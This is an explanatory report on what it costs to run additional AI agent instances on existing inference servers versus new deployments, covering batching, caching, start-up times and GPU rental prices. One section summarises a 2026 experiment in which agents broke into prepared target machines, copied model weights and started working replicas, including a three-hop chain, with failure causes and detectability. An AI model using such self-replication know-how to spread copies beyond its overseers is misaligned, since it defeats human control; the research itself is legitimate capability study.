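# The near-zero cost of starting extra AI agent instances on compute already under control

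## What it takes to start another copy of an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. It runs a command or opens a file, passes the result to the model, and acts on the model's next output. People sometimes say an agent is "copying itself" when they mean one of two different operations. One is starting a second agent that uses a model already loaded on a server. The new agent is just another process sending requests to that server, so it starts within seconds and needs no new chips. The other is putting the model itself on another machine, which requires suitable hardware, a copy of a very large set of files, and a fair amount of installation work.

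The difference matters when estimating how many agents a company, a government or an intruder could run on hardware it already controls. Many agents can share one chip, so the number of chips is a poor guide to the number of agents. But those agents also share the chip's output, so doubling the number of agents on a server may get much less than twice as much work done.

### Model, harness and server

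A language model works on tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. It uses its weights, the numbers that training produced, to compute which token is likely to follow a given sequence. Even a small model has a great many weights. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a model with 1.8 billion, which take up about 3.6 gigabytes. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so any number of tasks can use the same set at the same time.

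Everything specific to a task is in the context, the text the model receives as input for one call. The context consists of standing instructions, the user's request, and the record of what has happened so far. Each model has a context window, which is the maximum combined length of its input and output.

An inference server is the machine, or group of machines, that holds a model's weights and answers requests for its output. Its main chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), and it needs special software to run the model on them. Much of the evidence on how these servers behave comes from one such program, the open-source vLLM. A deployment is one set of weights loaded on an inference server.

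The harness is the ordinary program that turns a model into an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four things of a harness: a loop that alternates between model output and action, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the context, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. The model alone does none of this. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a model as a function from a context to an output, and reserves the word "agent" for a system that wraps one or more calls to that function with outside interaction. An agent instance is one running agent with its own task, context and harness process. Two instances can use the same deployment without access to each other's context.

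### One round of the agent loop

OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's own computer, shows how the parts fit together. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens when a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness assembles a context from instructions for the model, a list of available tools, a note on file permissions, the current working directory, and finally the user's request. It then sends this context over the network to an inference server.

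The server turns the text into tokens. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the whole input before writing anything, and it can process the input tokens in parallel. In the second stage, decode, the model produces its output one token at a time. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) explains that the speed of arithmetic limits prefill, while decode depends on how fast the chip can read from its memory.

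The output is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, here a shell command that prints the README. If it is a tool call, the server's work pauses while the harness runs the command on the user's computer. The harness then appends the command and its result to the context and sends the longer context back to the server for another prefill and decode. The loop ends when the output contains no tool call. *SAGA* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) puts the number of model calls at 10 to 100 per task, with a context that starts at 2,000 to 4,000 tokens and reaches 16,000 to 128,000 on complex tasks.

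Codex sends the full history with every request, so the server doesn't need to store anything about the agent between requests. Instances are distinguished by the record each one's harness keeps and the files each has changed. The server's address is a setting in Codex, and a second harness process set to the same address is a second instance.

### What the instances share on the server

In practice, servers save work by keeping some data between requests. As the model processes each token, its attention layers, which relate the token to earlier ones, compute numbers called keys and values that every later token will need. The server stores these in GPU memory as the KV cache, or context memory. If the earlier part of a conversation is still in the cache, a new round needs prefill only for the tokens that the harness has just appended, a step that *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based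 Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls "append prefill". If the server has dropped the cache, the model must process the whole context again. In *Agent Memory Below the Prompt*, Shkolnikov (2026) found that this took 15.7 seconds for a context of about 4,000 tokens on a laptop running a 12-billion-parameter model, compared with an estimated 0.4 seconds on a data-centre GPU. Each instance needs context memory for its own history, and this memory requirement often limits how many instances fit on a GPU.

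Batching means processing the next token of many instances in one pass over the weights. During decoding, the chip has to read the weights from memory even to produce a single token, and this takes most of the time. The same read can serve other instances. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how the software keeps their texts separate by joining all the sequences into one long one and masking it so that each token relates only to earlier tokens of its own sequence. The instances don't have to start and finish together. Under continuous batching, as Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture* describes it, the server checks for finished requests at every generation step and replaces them with waiting ones. Batching is the main reason one more agent on a lightly used server adds so little work for the chips.

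Prefix caching reuses stored keys and values across requests that begin with the same text. Instances of the same harness usually begin with the same instructions and tool definitions. vLLM splits the input into blocks, of 16 tokens by default, computes a fingerprint of each, and skips the computation for every leading block it has already stored. The match must be exact from the first token on. Bolin reports that an early version of Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which broke the match. Prefix caching shortens only prefill, so an instance still needs as many decode steps to write its output.

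### A new instance and a new deployment

A person or an agent can start another instance by launching a second harness process, giving it a task and connecting it to the existing deployment, without moving any model weights. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of agents' abilities, includes tools that let an agent spawn, list, wait for and end sub-agents. *RocketSmith* (2026) defines a sub-agent as a child agent instance with its own context window, instructions and selection of tools.

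A new deployment needs its own GPUs, with enough memory for the weights and for the contexts of the agents it will serve. Someone has to move the weights to the machine and install the serving software. According to Gordic, when vLLM starts up, it checks the device, builds the model's structure and reads the weights into GPU memory. It then runs a trial pass to measure how much memory is left, reserves that memory for the KV cache, and records sequences of GPU operations so that it can replay them quickly.

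| | Another instance on a running deployment | A new deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A little ordinary computing power for the harness | GPUs with room for the weights and for context memory |
| Weights | Already in GPU memory | Copy them to the new machine |
| Software | Start one more harness process | Install the inference server and its libraries, and a harness if agents are to run there too |
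| Start-up | None on the server | Start the server, load the weights, reserve context memory, prepare the GPU operations |
| Access | The server's address and, usually, a key | Control of the machine and a usable copy of the weights |
| First output | Send the context; prefill, then decode | The same, once the server is ready |

*InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the model loaded, the first token of an answer typically arrived in 0.08 to 0.81 seconds, while starting a server took from about 50 seconds for small models to about 300 for the largest. The test request had a length of only 1,000. An agent's opening context is a few times longer, so a real instance would take somewhat longer to begin, but the difference would still be large. The server start-up times don't include finding and equipping a machine.

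Better engineering may well narrow this gap. According to *Foundry* (2026), fast links between machines can already load a model with a trillion parameters in under two seconds. Unlike a new instance, a new deployment would still occupy a second set of GPUs, however quickly it started.

The row on access also separates people who can only start instances of a model from people who can also copy its weights. A customer who rents the use of a closed model can start instances of it, within the provider's limits, but has no weights to copy. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could install a model on a server they had broken into. For this reason, the agents that ran on Claude and GPT models had to copy the weights of Qwen, a freely available model, instead of their own.

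### Three meanings of "almost free"

The marginal cost of an agent instance is the extra time, money or displaced work that results from running one more. When people call an extra instance almost free, they may mean that nobody pays more money for it, that it adds little to electricity use, or that it takes nothing away from other users of the server. An instance can be almost free in one of these senses but not in another.

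Someone who owns a server, or rents one for a fixed monthly fee, pays nothing extra to run another instance on it, but a customer who pays by the token is charged from the new instance's first request.

The extra electricity a new instance uses depends on how busy the server is. If the server is already running decode passes for other agents, it is reading the model's weights anyway, and the new instance adds its own prefill, some arithmetic in each pass, and reads of its own KV cache. If the server was idle, all the work in each pass is extra, including reading the weights.

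The work that a new instance displaces is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't appear on any bill. Every instance takes up memory and a share of each forward pass. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* notes that a server's total output can rise while each client receives its tokens more slowly. A new instance with a long context can slow the others even more, since the prefill of one long input can fully occupy a GPU.

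Suppose a company rents a GPU server for a fixed monthly fee, so starting another agent on it does not change the bill. If an engineer starts a third agent at three in the morning, when only two are running, power use rises slightly and nobody notices a delay. If the engineer runs the same command at eleven the next morning, when other agents' contexts fill the server's memory, the new agent's request may have to wait. Once the server admits the request, its growing context can push a lower-priority request's context out of memory, and that request then has to go through prefill again. The new agent then displaces a lot of work, perhaps enough that customers complain.

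An intruder who runs agents on somebody else's server pays nothing, and all of the delay falls on the owner's work. Because extra agents can cause delays, saying that a server "can run" a certain number of them means little without a service level, which sets a minimum output speed and a maximum waiting time for each agent.

### Existing, waiting and executing

An instance exists as long as its harness process runs and keeps its context. This alone uses no GPU time, so many instances can exist alongside a small server.

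An instance spends much of its time waiting, either for a tool or for memory. While it waits for a tool, the server has no request from it. Guo and colleagues cite production records in which the typical code-execution call took 180 milliseconds, but one in a hundred took 28 seconds or longer. When an instance waits for memory, the harness has sent its request, but the request sits in the server's queue because too few blocks of KV cache are free. Both kinds of waiting look much the same to a user, but only queueing is a sign that the server is short of capacity.

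An instance is executing when its request is part of the pass that the server is currently computing. It may still be in prefill at that point, and it produces a steady stream of tokens only in decode. Strictly, a count of the agents at work at a given moment should include only the instances in decode.

Tool calls create an awkward choice for the server. Keeping a paused instance's context in memory blocks space that another could use, and throwing it away means repeating the prefill when the tool finishes. vLLM takes a middle course by marking the blocks as free but leaving their contents in place until another request needs the space. How much this matters depends a good deal on the software. On a cluster of 32 GPUs serving coding agents with an older version of vLLM, Guo and colleagues found that 38% of the time went on rebuilding context memory that the server had discarded during tool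 calls, and that tasks took 6.0 times as long as the model's computation alone. A newer version with prefix caching brought that down to 3.5 times. (They were presenting a scheduler of their own, which reached 1.5.)

Sub-agents make instances even harder to count. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs a public benchmark of inference hardware, counts live agent clients. A test with 50 clients can have more than 50 requests in progress when several clients are running sub-agents, and fewer when many are waiting for tools. Each sub-agent has its own context and is a separate instance, so a test of "50 agents" can involve well over 50 instances.

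## Copying an agent to a new server: the Palisade experiment of 2026

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, working for the AI safety group Palisade Research, published an experiment in which agents had to put working copies of themselves on other machines. Each copy was a new deployment with its own harness. The results show how long this more demanding kind of copying can take, and how often it fails, when an agent has to do all the setup itself.

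### What the agents had to do

Most of the runs used Qwen models, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba publishes. The larger one, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion weights and ran on two Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The smaller one, Qwen3.6-27B, has 27 billion weights and ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU, also with 80 GB.

For each run, the researchers started two containers, which are software environments that behave like separate machines. The host container held the agent and the model it was using. The researchers had prepared a weakness in the target container, which the agent first had to exploit to gain access. It then had to get the model's weights onto the target, install vLLM and a harness, and start the server. The run counted as a success only if the new copy, or replica, answered requests. Nobody helped the agent after it received its instructions.

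The Qwen agents split this work in two. Once an agent had access to the target, it was supposed to launch a sub-agent on the host to do the copying, because a single context window could run out before both jobs were finished. The sub-agent used the model already loaded on the host, so every successful Qwen run involved starting an extra instance, which took little additional compute, before building a new deployment, which took much more. The 122B model gained full control of the target in 30 runs but launched the sub-agent in only 15 of them.

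Excluding refusals, the 27B model produced a replica that answered requests in 16 of 48 runs (33%), and the 122B model did so in 9 of 47 (19%). The 27B model refused the task in 11 of 59 runs, and the 122B model in 77 of 124. The smaller model's higher success rate is weak evidence that it is better at the task, because there were few runs (the 95% confidence intervals are about 22 to 47% and 10 to 33%) and the two models used different harnesses.

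Agents often got the weights onto the target but failed at a later step. The table shows results for some of the models at the last three steps, again excluding refusals. The Claude and GPT agents were copying the 122B Qwen model.

| Model running the agent | Runs | Weights on the target | Server started | Replica answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
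| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 29 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 22 | 1 | 0 |

Across all ten models that Air and colleagues tried on this first target, the weights arrived in 186 runs, and 78 of those (42%) ended with a working replica. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures in the copying phase to transfers that timed out and context windows that overflowed. In a minority of the successful runs, the agent downloaded the same files from the public site Hugging Face instead of copying them from the host.

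In an earlier experiment, in March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models at Fudan University in Shanghai for *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Each agent already had access to the target device, so it did not have to break in. The device had only basic software on it, and the agent had to work out what else to install. Each model had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 copied themselves. One model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in one of its ten trials, and one with 123 billion succeeded in seven.

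Pan and colleagues also required that the replica keep running if the original stopped, so they tested models whose weights anyone can download. A second agent that used GPT through OpenAI's servers would be a working second instance, but it would not have counted as a copy because it would stop working if OpenAI shut those servers down.

### Three new deployments in 2 hours 41 minutes

In both experiments the containers ran on a single physical server, so the weights never had to cross a real network. To test copying between separate machines, Air and colleagues rented one each in Canada, the US, Finland and India. The first three each had an A100 and the one in India had an H100. They started an agent running the 27B model on the Canadian machine and gave it one prompt. It gained access to the American machine, set up its weights, server and harness there, and started a new agent with the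 same prompt. That agent did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next one to the Indian machine.

The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes in total, an average of about 54 minutes each. The paper doesn't give a time for each hop, but elsewhere the researchers put one replication at 30 to 60 minutes, which is consistent with that average.

A single chain is thin evidence, and in this one everything worked. If each hop had the same one-in-three chance as the container runs, and the hops were independent, only about one chain in 27 would get through all three. So 54 minutes is best read as the time for a successful copy. The time spent on failures comes on top. (How such copies might multiply over many hops, which Palisade models in a simulator, is a separate question.)

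The conditions were also very favourable to the agent. Each target had one easily exploited weakness and none of the usual protections, such as intrusion detection or limits on repeated requests, and nobody was defending it. The prompt told the agent which machine to attack, and that machine already had a suitable GPU and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think that the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs, which they didn't test.

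In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts also said that moving files this large across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence added that the most powerful models currently need too much hardware to spread this way. Air and colleagues agree that large transfers and new server processes are detectable, but point out that both are routine wherever people run AI models.

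These limits greatly affect estimates of how likely such an attack is, but they are less relevant to the cost of a new deployment, because the steps are the same whether or not the person setting it up has permission.

### Where the time goes

Models commonly use two bytes per parameter, so the weights of a model with 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB, or 432 gigabits. Transferring them at 1 gigabit per second takes at least 432 seconds, a little over seven minutes, and a real transfer between continents would usually be slower. The minimum falls to 43 seconds at 10 gigabits per second and rises to 72 minutes at 100 megabits per second, which is longer than the average hop in the chain.

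Storing the weights at lower precision shortens the transfer. The 122B model's files came to about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter. At two bytes per parameter they would have been 244 GB, more than the 160 GB of memory on two H100s. At 1 gigabit per second, 119 GB takes about 16 minutes to transfer. Air and colleagues don't give the size of the 27B model's files, but at one byte per parameter they would take under four minutes.

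The agent then installs the inference server and its libraries. The experiment has no separate timing for this step, and the time probably varies a lot. An agent starting with a bare machine has to find out what is missing, download it and deal with any incompatible versions. A company that does this regularly would keep a disk image with everything already installed.

The last step is starting the server, which engineers call a cold start. Kabakibo and colleagues measured it for 22 models with vLLM, on machines that already had the software and the weights. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters took 20.3 seconds to become ready on an H100. Most of the work ran on the CPU and kept one core fully busy. The time was almost the same on the L40S, a much less powerful GPU, so a better GPU doesn't make the start much quicker.

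Reading the weights into the GPU was a small part of the start-up, and the time grew in proportion to their size. It took almost five seconds for a model with 16 billion parameters when the files were already in the machine's main memory. At that rate, 54 GB would need eight or nine seconds, and perhaps twice that from a fast disk. A new machine also has to compile the model's operations, which took 11 to 21 seconds, compared with 3 to 6 seconds to load the results of an earlier compilation. These figures exclude the time to start a container or fetch files over a network.

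Larger models take longer to prepare. *Foundry* reports that vLLM needed 36 to 48 seconds to prepare a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and 650 seconds, almost 11 minutes, for one with 235 billion spread over eight H200 GPUs. These times exclude loading the weights and starting the basic software. The server spent most of the 11 minutes recording sequences of GPU operations, a separate one for every batch size from 1 to 512. Storing the 235-billion-parameter model at lower precision cut the time to between 136 and 146 seconds. The paper's own system, also called Foundry, saves the recordings in advance, and with it the same model was ready in 3.9 seconds.

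Based on these measurements, a 27B model would probably take one to two minutes to start for the first time on a new machine. Adding seven minutes for the transfer gives about nine minutes, one sixth of the average hop. The other 45 minutes were spent on gaining access, installing software, any network delays, and the agent's own model calls and mistakes. Nobody has published how the time divides among these.

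An operator who doesn't have to break in and already has the software installed could plausibly have a new 27B deployment running in 10 to 15 minutes over a good connection. If the weights are already on the machine's disk, it takes a minute or two. The 54-minute figure therefore overstates the time for an organisation that runs servers every day, and probably understates it for someone who first has to order the hardware.

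### The price of a new deployment

A customer can rent the same hardware without breaking into anything. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, compared the prices of 13 providers in November 2026 and found that an A100 with 80 GB cost between $1.09 and $5.03 an hour. Its own price was the lowest on the list, so the comparison is also an advertisement, but the range is broad enough to be useful. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA A100 GPU Price in 2026* (2026) gave a price of $1.49 an hour in March, with billing by the minute. (Jarvislabs also supplied the Indian machine in the Palisade chain.)

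According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that H100 rental prices had risen by 35% since January 2026 and that even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year, so the March price may be somewhat out of date.

The 122B model needs two H100s. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a transaction price of $2.74 per GPU-hour and a median advertised price of $3.53. Two H100s would cost $5.48 an hour at the transaction price and $7.06 at the advertised price, both within the $5 to $8 range that Air and colleagues gave in May. Some providers charge more. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its hourly H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, or $9 for two, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator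 Hikes Prices*.

The table shows what these rents come to, assuming a 730-hour month. It excludes the costs of storage, data transfer and labor.

| | 27B model on one A100 | 122B model on two H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $1.09 to $5.03 | $5.48 to $9.00 |
| A set-up of 15 minutes | $0.27 to $1.26 | $1.37 to $2.25 |
| A set-up of 54 minutes | $0.98 to $4.53 | $4.93 to $8.10 |
| One month | about $800 to $3,700 | about $4,000 to $6,600 |

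Setting up a new deployment is cheap, even at the pace of the Palisade agents, but keeping it running is expensive. Renting a server for an afternoon costs a few dollars to a few dozen, while renting one continuously costs hundreds or thousands of dollars a month. Buying the hardware is also expensive. Jarvislabs puts the price of a new A100 at $7,000 to $15,000, not counting the rest of the machine or its electricity.

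Rent on a new server starts while the server is still copying files and can't yet run an agent. An operator with room on a server that is already running avoids both this rent and the wait.

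## Adding agents to a server that is already running: a worked example

In this example, an operator has rented an A100 with 80 GB of memory and loaded a model with 27 billion parameters, the same size as the smaller Qwen model in the Palisade experiment. One agent is already using the server. The effect of adding a second agent, or a sixty-fourth, depends mainly on how fast the chip reads its memory and does arithmetic.

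The example assumes a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. It also ignores the memory that context takes up, so it overstates the server's spare capacity.

### The time for one decode step

In each decode step, the GPU reads all 54 GB of weights, stored at two bytes per parameter, and produces one token for every agent in the batch. An A100 reads about 2 TB per second, so a step takes 27 milliseconds. The server completes 37 steps per second, so an agent running alone gets 37 tokens per second.

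Each token also needs arithmetic, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 54 billion operations. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second for numbers of this precision, so the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.173 milliseconds. The chip can calculate while it reads, so the slower of the two activities sets the pace:

step time = the larger of 27 ms and (0.173 ms × number of agents decoding)

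With one agent, the arithmetic takes up less than 1% of the step. With 16 agents it takes 2.8 milliseconds, well within the 27 milliseconds the GPU needs for reading. The two times become equal at about 156 agents, and arithmetic slows the step down only beyond that point.

Model size doesn't affect this crossover, because a larger model takes proportionally longer both to read and to compute. But storing the weights at a lower precision of one byte per parameter, with the arithmetic unchanged, would halve the reading time and lower the crossover to 78 agents.

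All this assumes that a new agent can join the batch at any step. Earlier servers typically assembled a fixed batch and ran it until the longest answer was finished. On this A100, a request that just missed a batch containing a 500-token answer would have waited 13.5 seconds. Orca, which researchers from Seoul National University and FriendliAI presented in 2022, instead revised the batch after every step. Guo and colleagues count Orca among the systems that pioneered this method, called continuous batching.

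### Why real servers fall short

No real server would run 156 agents on this A100 at full speed. In every step the GPU also has to read each agent's context memory separately, whereas it reads the weights once for all of them. Prefill for new requests takes GPU time away from decoding, and software never quite reaches a chip's rated speed. Even without these slowdowns, the GPU would run out of memory for the agents' contexts well before the 156th.

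Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, measured how much batching increases throughput. On an H200, a newer Nvidia GPU, vLLM processed 6.3 times as many tokens per second with 16 requests as with one, 12.6 times as many with 64, and 21 times as many with 512. On the less powerful RTX Pro 6000, doubling the requests from 256 to 512 increased throughput by less than 4%.

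These counts include both input and output tokens, so they probably understate the gain for decoding alone. Batching does little to speed up prefill, which already keeps the arithmetic units busy. But agents send a lot of input, so a measure that includes prefill is relevant to them.

The table compares the ideal calculation with a rougher one that assumes the A100 gains as much from batching as the H200 did. All figures are in tokens per second.

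| Agents decoding | Ideal total | Ideal, per agent | Total with H200-like gains | Per agent with H200-like gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 4 | 148 | 37 | 109 | 27 |
| 16 | 593 | 37 | 233 | 15 |
| 64 | 2,370 | 37 | 465 | 7 |

A well-run server would probably perform somewhere between the two calculations. Even in the rougher one, 16 agents together produce six times as much as one. But each runs at less than half the speed it would alone, and with 64 agents an operator could not keep a promise of 10 tokens per second.

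The table counts only agents that are decoding, so the number running can be somewhat higher.

### From launch to first token

The first step in starting another agent is to start its harness. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the resources that the coding agent Claude Code used during 144 software engineering tasks. Early in a task, before the heavy tool calls, Claude Code used about 185 MB of main memory, not much more than a few browser tabs.

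Coding agents usually run their commands in a sandbox, a container that keeps their mistakes from affecting the rest of the machine. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, starting the container and the harness took 31 to 48% of the total task time. Tasks lasted 5.8 minutes on average with one model and 10.8 with the other, so startup took roughly two to five minutes. Many inference servers start faster than that when the weights are already on disk.

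Most of this delay came from the container software, Podman, which had to remap the ownership of the files in each container image. The images averaged 3.5 GB, and the largest was 17.3 GB. Downloading them would have taken extra time. An operator can avoid the wait by preparing containers in advance or by letting several agents share one. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes some systems that give each request its own tool container and others that use a shared one. Sharing is quicker, but the agents can then interfere with each other's files and processes. An agent therefore starts within seconds only if it needs no new sandbox or one is already prepared.

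Once the harness has a task, it sends the first context to the server for prefill. Suppose the instructions and tool definitions come to 8,000 tokens and the task to 500. At the A100's rated speed, prefilling the whole context takes about 1.5 seconds. If the instructions and tool definitions are already in the prefix cache from an earlier agent, the server only has to prefill the 500 task tokens, which takes about 0.09 seconds. The first output token follows almost immediately, and each later one takes another decode step.

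The real times would be longer than the calculated ones. In *PrefixBench-H100*, a server running a 7-billion-parameter model took 345 milliseconds to produce the first token when 8,192 tokens of the input were not in the cache, about twice the time the same arithmetic gives for its H100. With those tokens cached, the time fell to 53 milliseconds.

Some harnesses send much longer instructions. *Full-Stack Optimizations for Agentic Inference with Dynamo* (Dhanani and Kosec, 2026) puts an agent's system prompt and tool definitions at about 32,000 tokens, which would take at least 5.5 seconds to prefill on the A100 without a cache. In larger deployments, several groups of GPUs each hold their own copy of the weights. Dhanani and Kosec point out that if a lead agent starts four sub-agents and the requests go to four different groups, each group has to process the shared instructions itself, unless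 the groups can fetch the stored keys and values from one another. After the first call in a Claude Code session, 85 to 97% of the input was already in the cache, provided the session's requests kept going to the same group.

When a long prompt is already cached, the slowest part of starting an agent may be turning the text into tokens, which vLLM does on the CPU. In *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026), this step took 56 to 76% of the time to the first token for prompts of 32,000 tokens or more, on an H100 with the prefix already cached. Faster tokenization software cut the share to a few percent, so operators can fix this without buying anything.

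Starting many agents at once is also slower than starting one. With a shared prompt of 4,096 tokens, the vLLM server in *PrefixBench-H100* typically took 42 milliseconds to produce the first token for a single request and 759 milliseconds when 32 requests arrived together. The cache worked just as well in both cases. Requests spent about a fifth of the longer time waiting in the queue, and the prefills also took much longer. Another serving program, TensorRT-LLM, took 319 milliseconds for the same burst. With either program, 32 agents with sandboxes ready could all have started within a second or two.

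### When the CPU or main memory runs out first

Harnesses and sandboxes share the machine's CPU and main memory. Zheng and colleagues found that their agents used little CPU, averaging 7.6% of one core with one model and 13.2% with the other. Memory was the tighter limit, because a test run or software installation could raise an agent's use from 185 MB to between 2 and 4 GB for a second or two.

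A machine with 128 GB of memory holds 32 to 64 agents if the operator reserves enough for every agent's peak. It could hold almost 700 if every agent stayed at the 185 MB baseline. The right number lies between these, because the peaks are short and rarely coincide. If the operator runs too many agents and memory runs out, the operating system may kill an agent's processes, and the agent can lose all its work.

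In a test by Raj and colleagues, the limit was instead the CPU, which couldn't keep up with the agents' tools even though the GPU could have served more agents. They ran a coding agent on a machine with an H200 GPU and a 72-core CPU, and raised the number of simultaneous tasks from 64 to 128. Model calls took only 6% longer on average, but the agents' shell commands took 94% longer because there were more of them than cores to run them on. Doubling the number of tasks therefore raised throughput by less than a fifth.

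The two results are compatible. Zheng and colleagues' agents spent much of their time waiting for the model, which left the CPU mostly idle. A faster GPU shortens those waits, so agents run their tools sooner and load the CPU more. In Raj and colleagues' tests, running commands took up to 38% of a coding task's time on the weaker GPU and up to 65% on the H200.

A smaller machine can slow down with as few as eight agents. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on a desktop processor, with one core for each agent. The median time that a task spent on the CPU was 11.1 seconds with either one or four agents, but 13.4 seconds with eight. Eight agents still got through more than six times as much of this work as one in the same time. The model's answers were played back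 from recordings with an artificial delay, so a live server might behave somewhat differently.

Agents sharing a server can slow each other down even when it has plenty of cores. Adiletta and colleagues cite a test by Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, of eight Codex sandboxes on a 128-core machine. The sandboxes took 1.22 times as long when they shared all the cores as when each had 16 to itself. Chang and colleagues did not identify which part of the hardware caused the slowdown.

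Raising these limits does not require another GPU. The harness and the sandbox can run on a different machine from the model, as they do when Codex runs on a user's laptop, and ordinary servers are much cheaper to rent than GPU servers. An operator who runs out of cores or main memory can add more without copying the weights.

### What the operator pays

Jarvislabs rents out an A100 for $1.49 an hour. At that price, a million output tokens cost about $11.20 if a single agent writes without pause. With 16 agents, the average falls to $0.70 in the ideal calculation and $1.78 in the rougher one. In both, the sixteenth agent adds almost no cash cost, as long as the CPU and main memory have room for it.

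The output that existing agents lose is a better measure of the burden of adding new ones. In the ideal calculation, they lose nothing until the 156th agent starts. On the rougher figures, going from 16 agents to 64 raises total output from 233 to 465 tokens per second. The 48 new agents together produce about 349 tokens per second, while the original 16 drop from 233 to 116. So about a third of the new agents' output is offset by what the original agents lose.

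Beyond the crossover, adding agents does not increase total output. With 312 agents, a step would take 54 milliseconds and total output would be about 5,800 tokens per second, the same as with 156, so each agent would produce half as much.

Starting a new agent also briefly delays those already running. If the server ran the uncached 8,500-token prefill in one go, 16 other agents would stop for about 1.5 seconds and together lose almost 900 tokens of output. With the instructions cached, they would lose about 50. Many servers split long prefills into pieces and mix them with decode steps, so the other agents slow down slightly for a while instead of stopping.

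On a busy server, the operator has to choose between more agents and faster ones, and choosing faster ones can sacrifice most of the chip's output. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · GPU 对比*, an H100 running DeepSeek R1, a large model with public weights, handled 266 tokens per second in total when each user received 42 per second. The total fell to 73 at 71 per user and to 23 at 100 per user, while the cost of a million tokens rose from $1.36 to $15.70.

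Scheduling involves a similar choice. Guo and colleagues' scheduler finishes agents' tasks sooner by keeping their context memory in place during tool calls, but its peak throughput is about 30% lower than that of a scheduler built for volume. It suits an engineer waiting at a screen, but a batch of agents that runs overnight gets more done with the scheduler built for volume.

### A check against DeepSeek's servers in early 2025

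DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made R1, published an overview of its service on 1 March 2025, as Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reported. The hardware is now old and most of the users were probably people chatting, but the figures show batching in a large commercial service.

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the service's figures for 24 hours on 27 and 28 February. The service received 608 billion input tokens, found 56.3% of them in a disk cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens. Answers arrived at 20 to 22 tokens per second on average. A node, a machine with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs, handled about 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens per second in decode.

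Dividing the day's totals by these rates gives about 95 nodes for prefill and 131 for decode, or 227 in all. According to Huanqiu's *DeepSeek知乎披露开源周数据 理论利润率达545%*, DeepSeek put its cost for the day at $87,072, assuming rent of $2 per GPU-hour. That cost also works out to 227 nodes, so the figures are at least consistent with each other.

They also have some independent support. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test of the open-source serving program SGLang on 12 nodes with eight H100s each. Each node produced 22,300 output tokens per second. The test was easier than DeepSeek's real service because its inputs were only 2,000 tokens long, whereas output tokens on DeepSeek's servers had an average context of 4,989 tokens.

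At 20 to 22 tokens per second per answer, each decoding node was writing about 700 answers at once, or almost 90 per GPU. The decode-step calculation suggests that arithmetic was not yet the limit, and this seems to be right. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so applying the weights took about 137 trillion operations per second on each GPU. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) lists the H800's peak as 989 trillion at two bytes per number and 1,979 trillion at one byte. Applying the weights therefore used 14% of the two-byte peak or 7% of the one-byte peak. Attention needed more arithmetic, but probably not enough to reach the GPU's limit.

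The A100 calculation doesn't fully apply to DeepSeek's models, because they are mixture-of-experts models. Their 671 billion parameters are divided into parts called experts, and each token uses only some of them. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that different requests need different experts, so the amount of weights the GPUs must read at first grows almost in proportion to the batch. At large batch sizes, they read close to the full 671 billion. A second or third agent therefore adds more weights to read than it would on a dense model, and an extra agent adds very few only when the batch already uses nearly every expert. DeepSeek dealt with this by spreading the experts over many nodes and pooling requests from a very large number of users.

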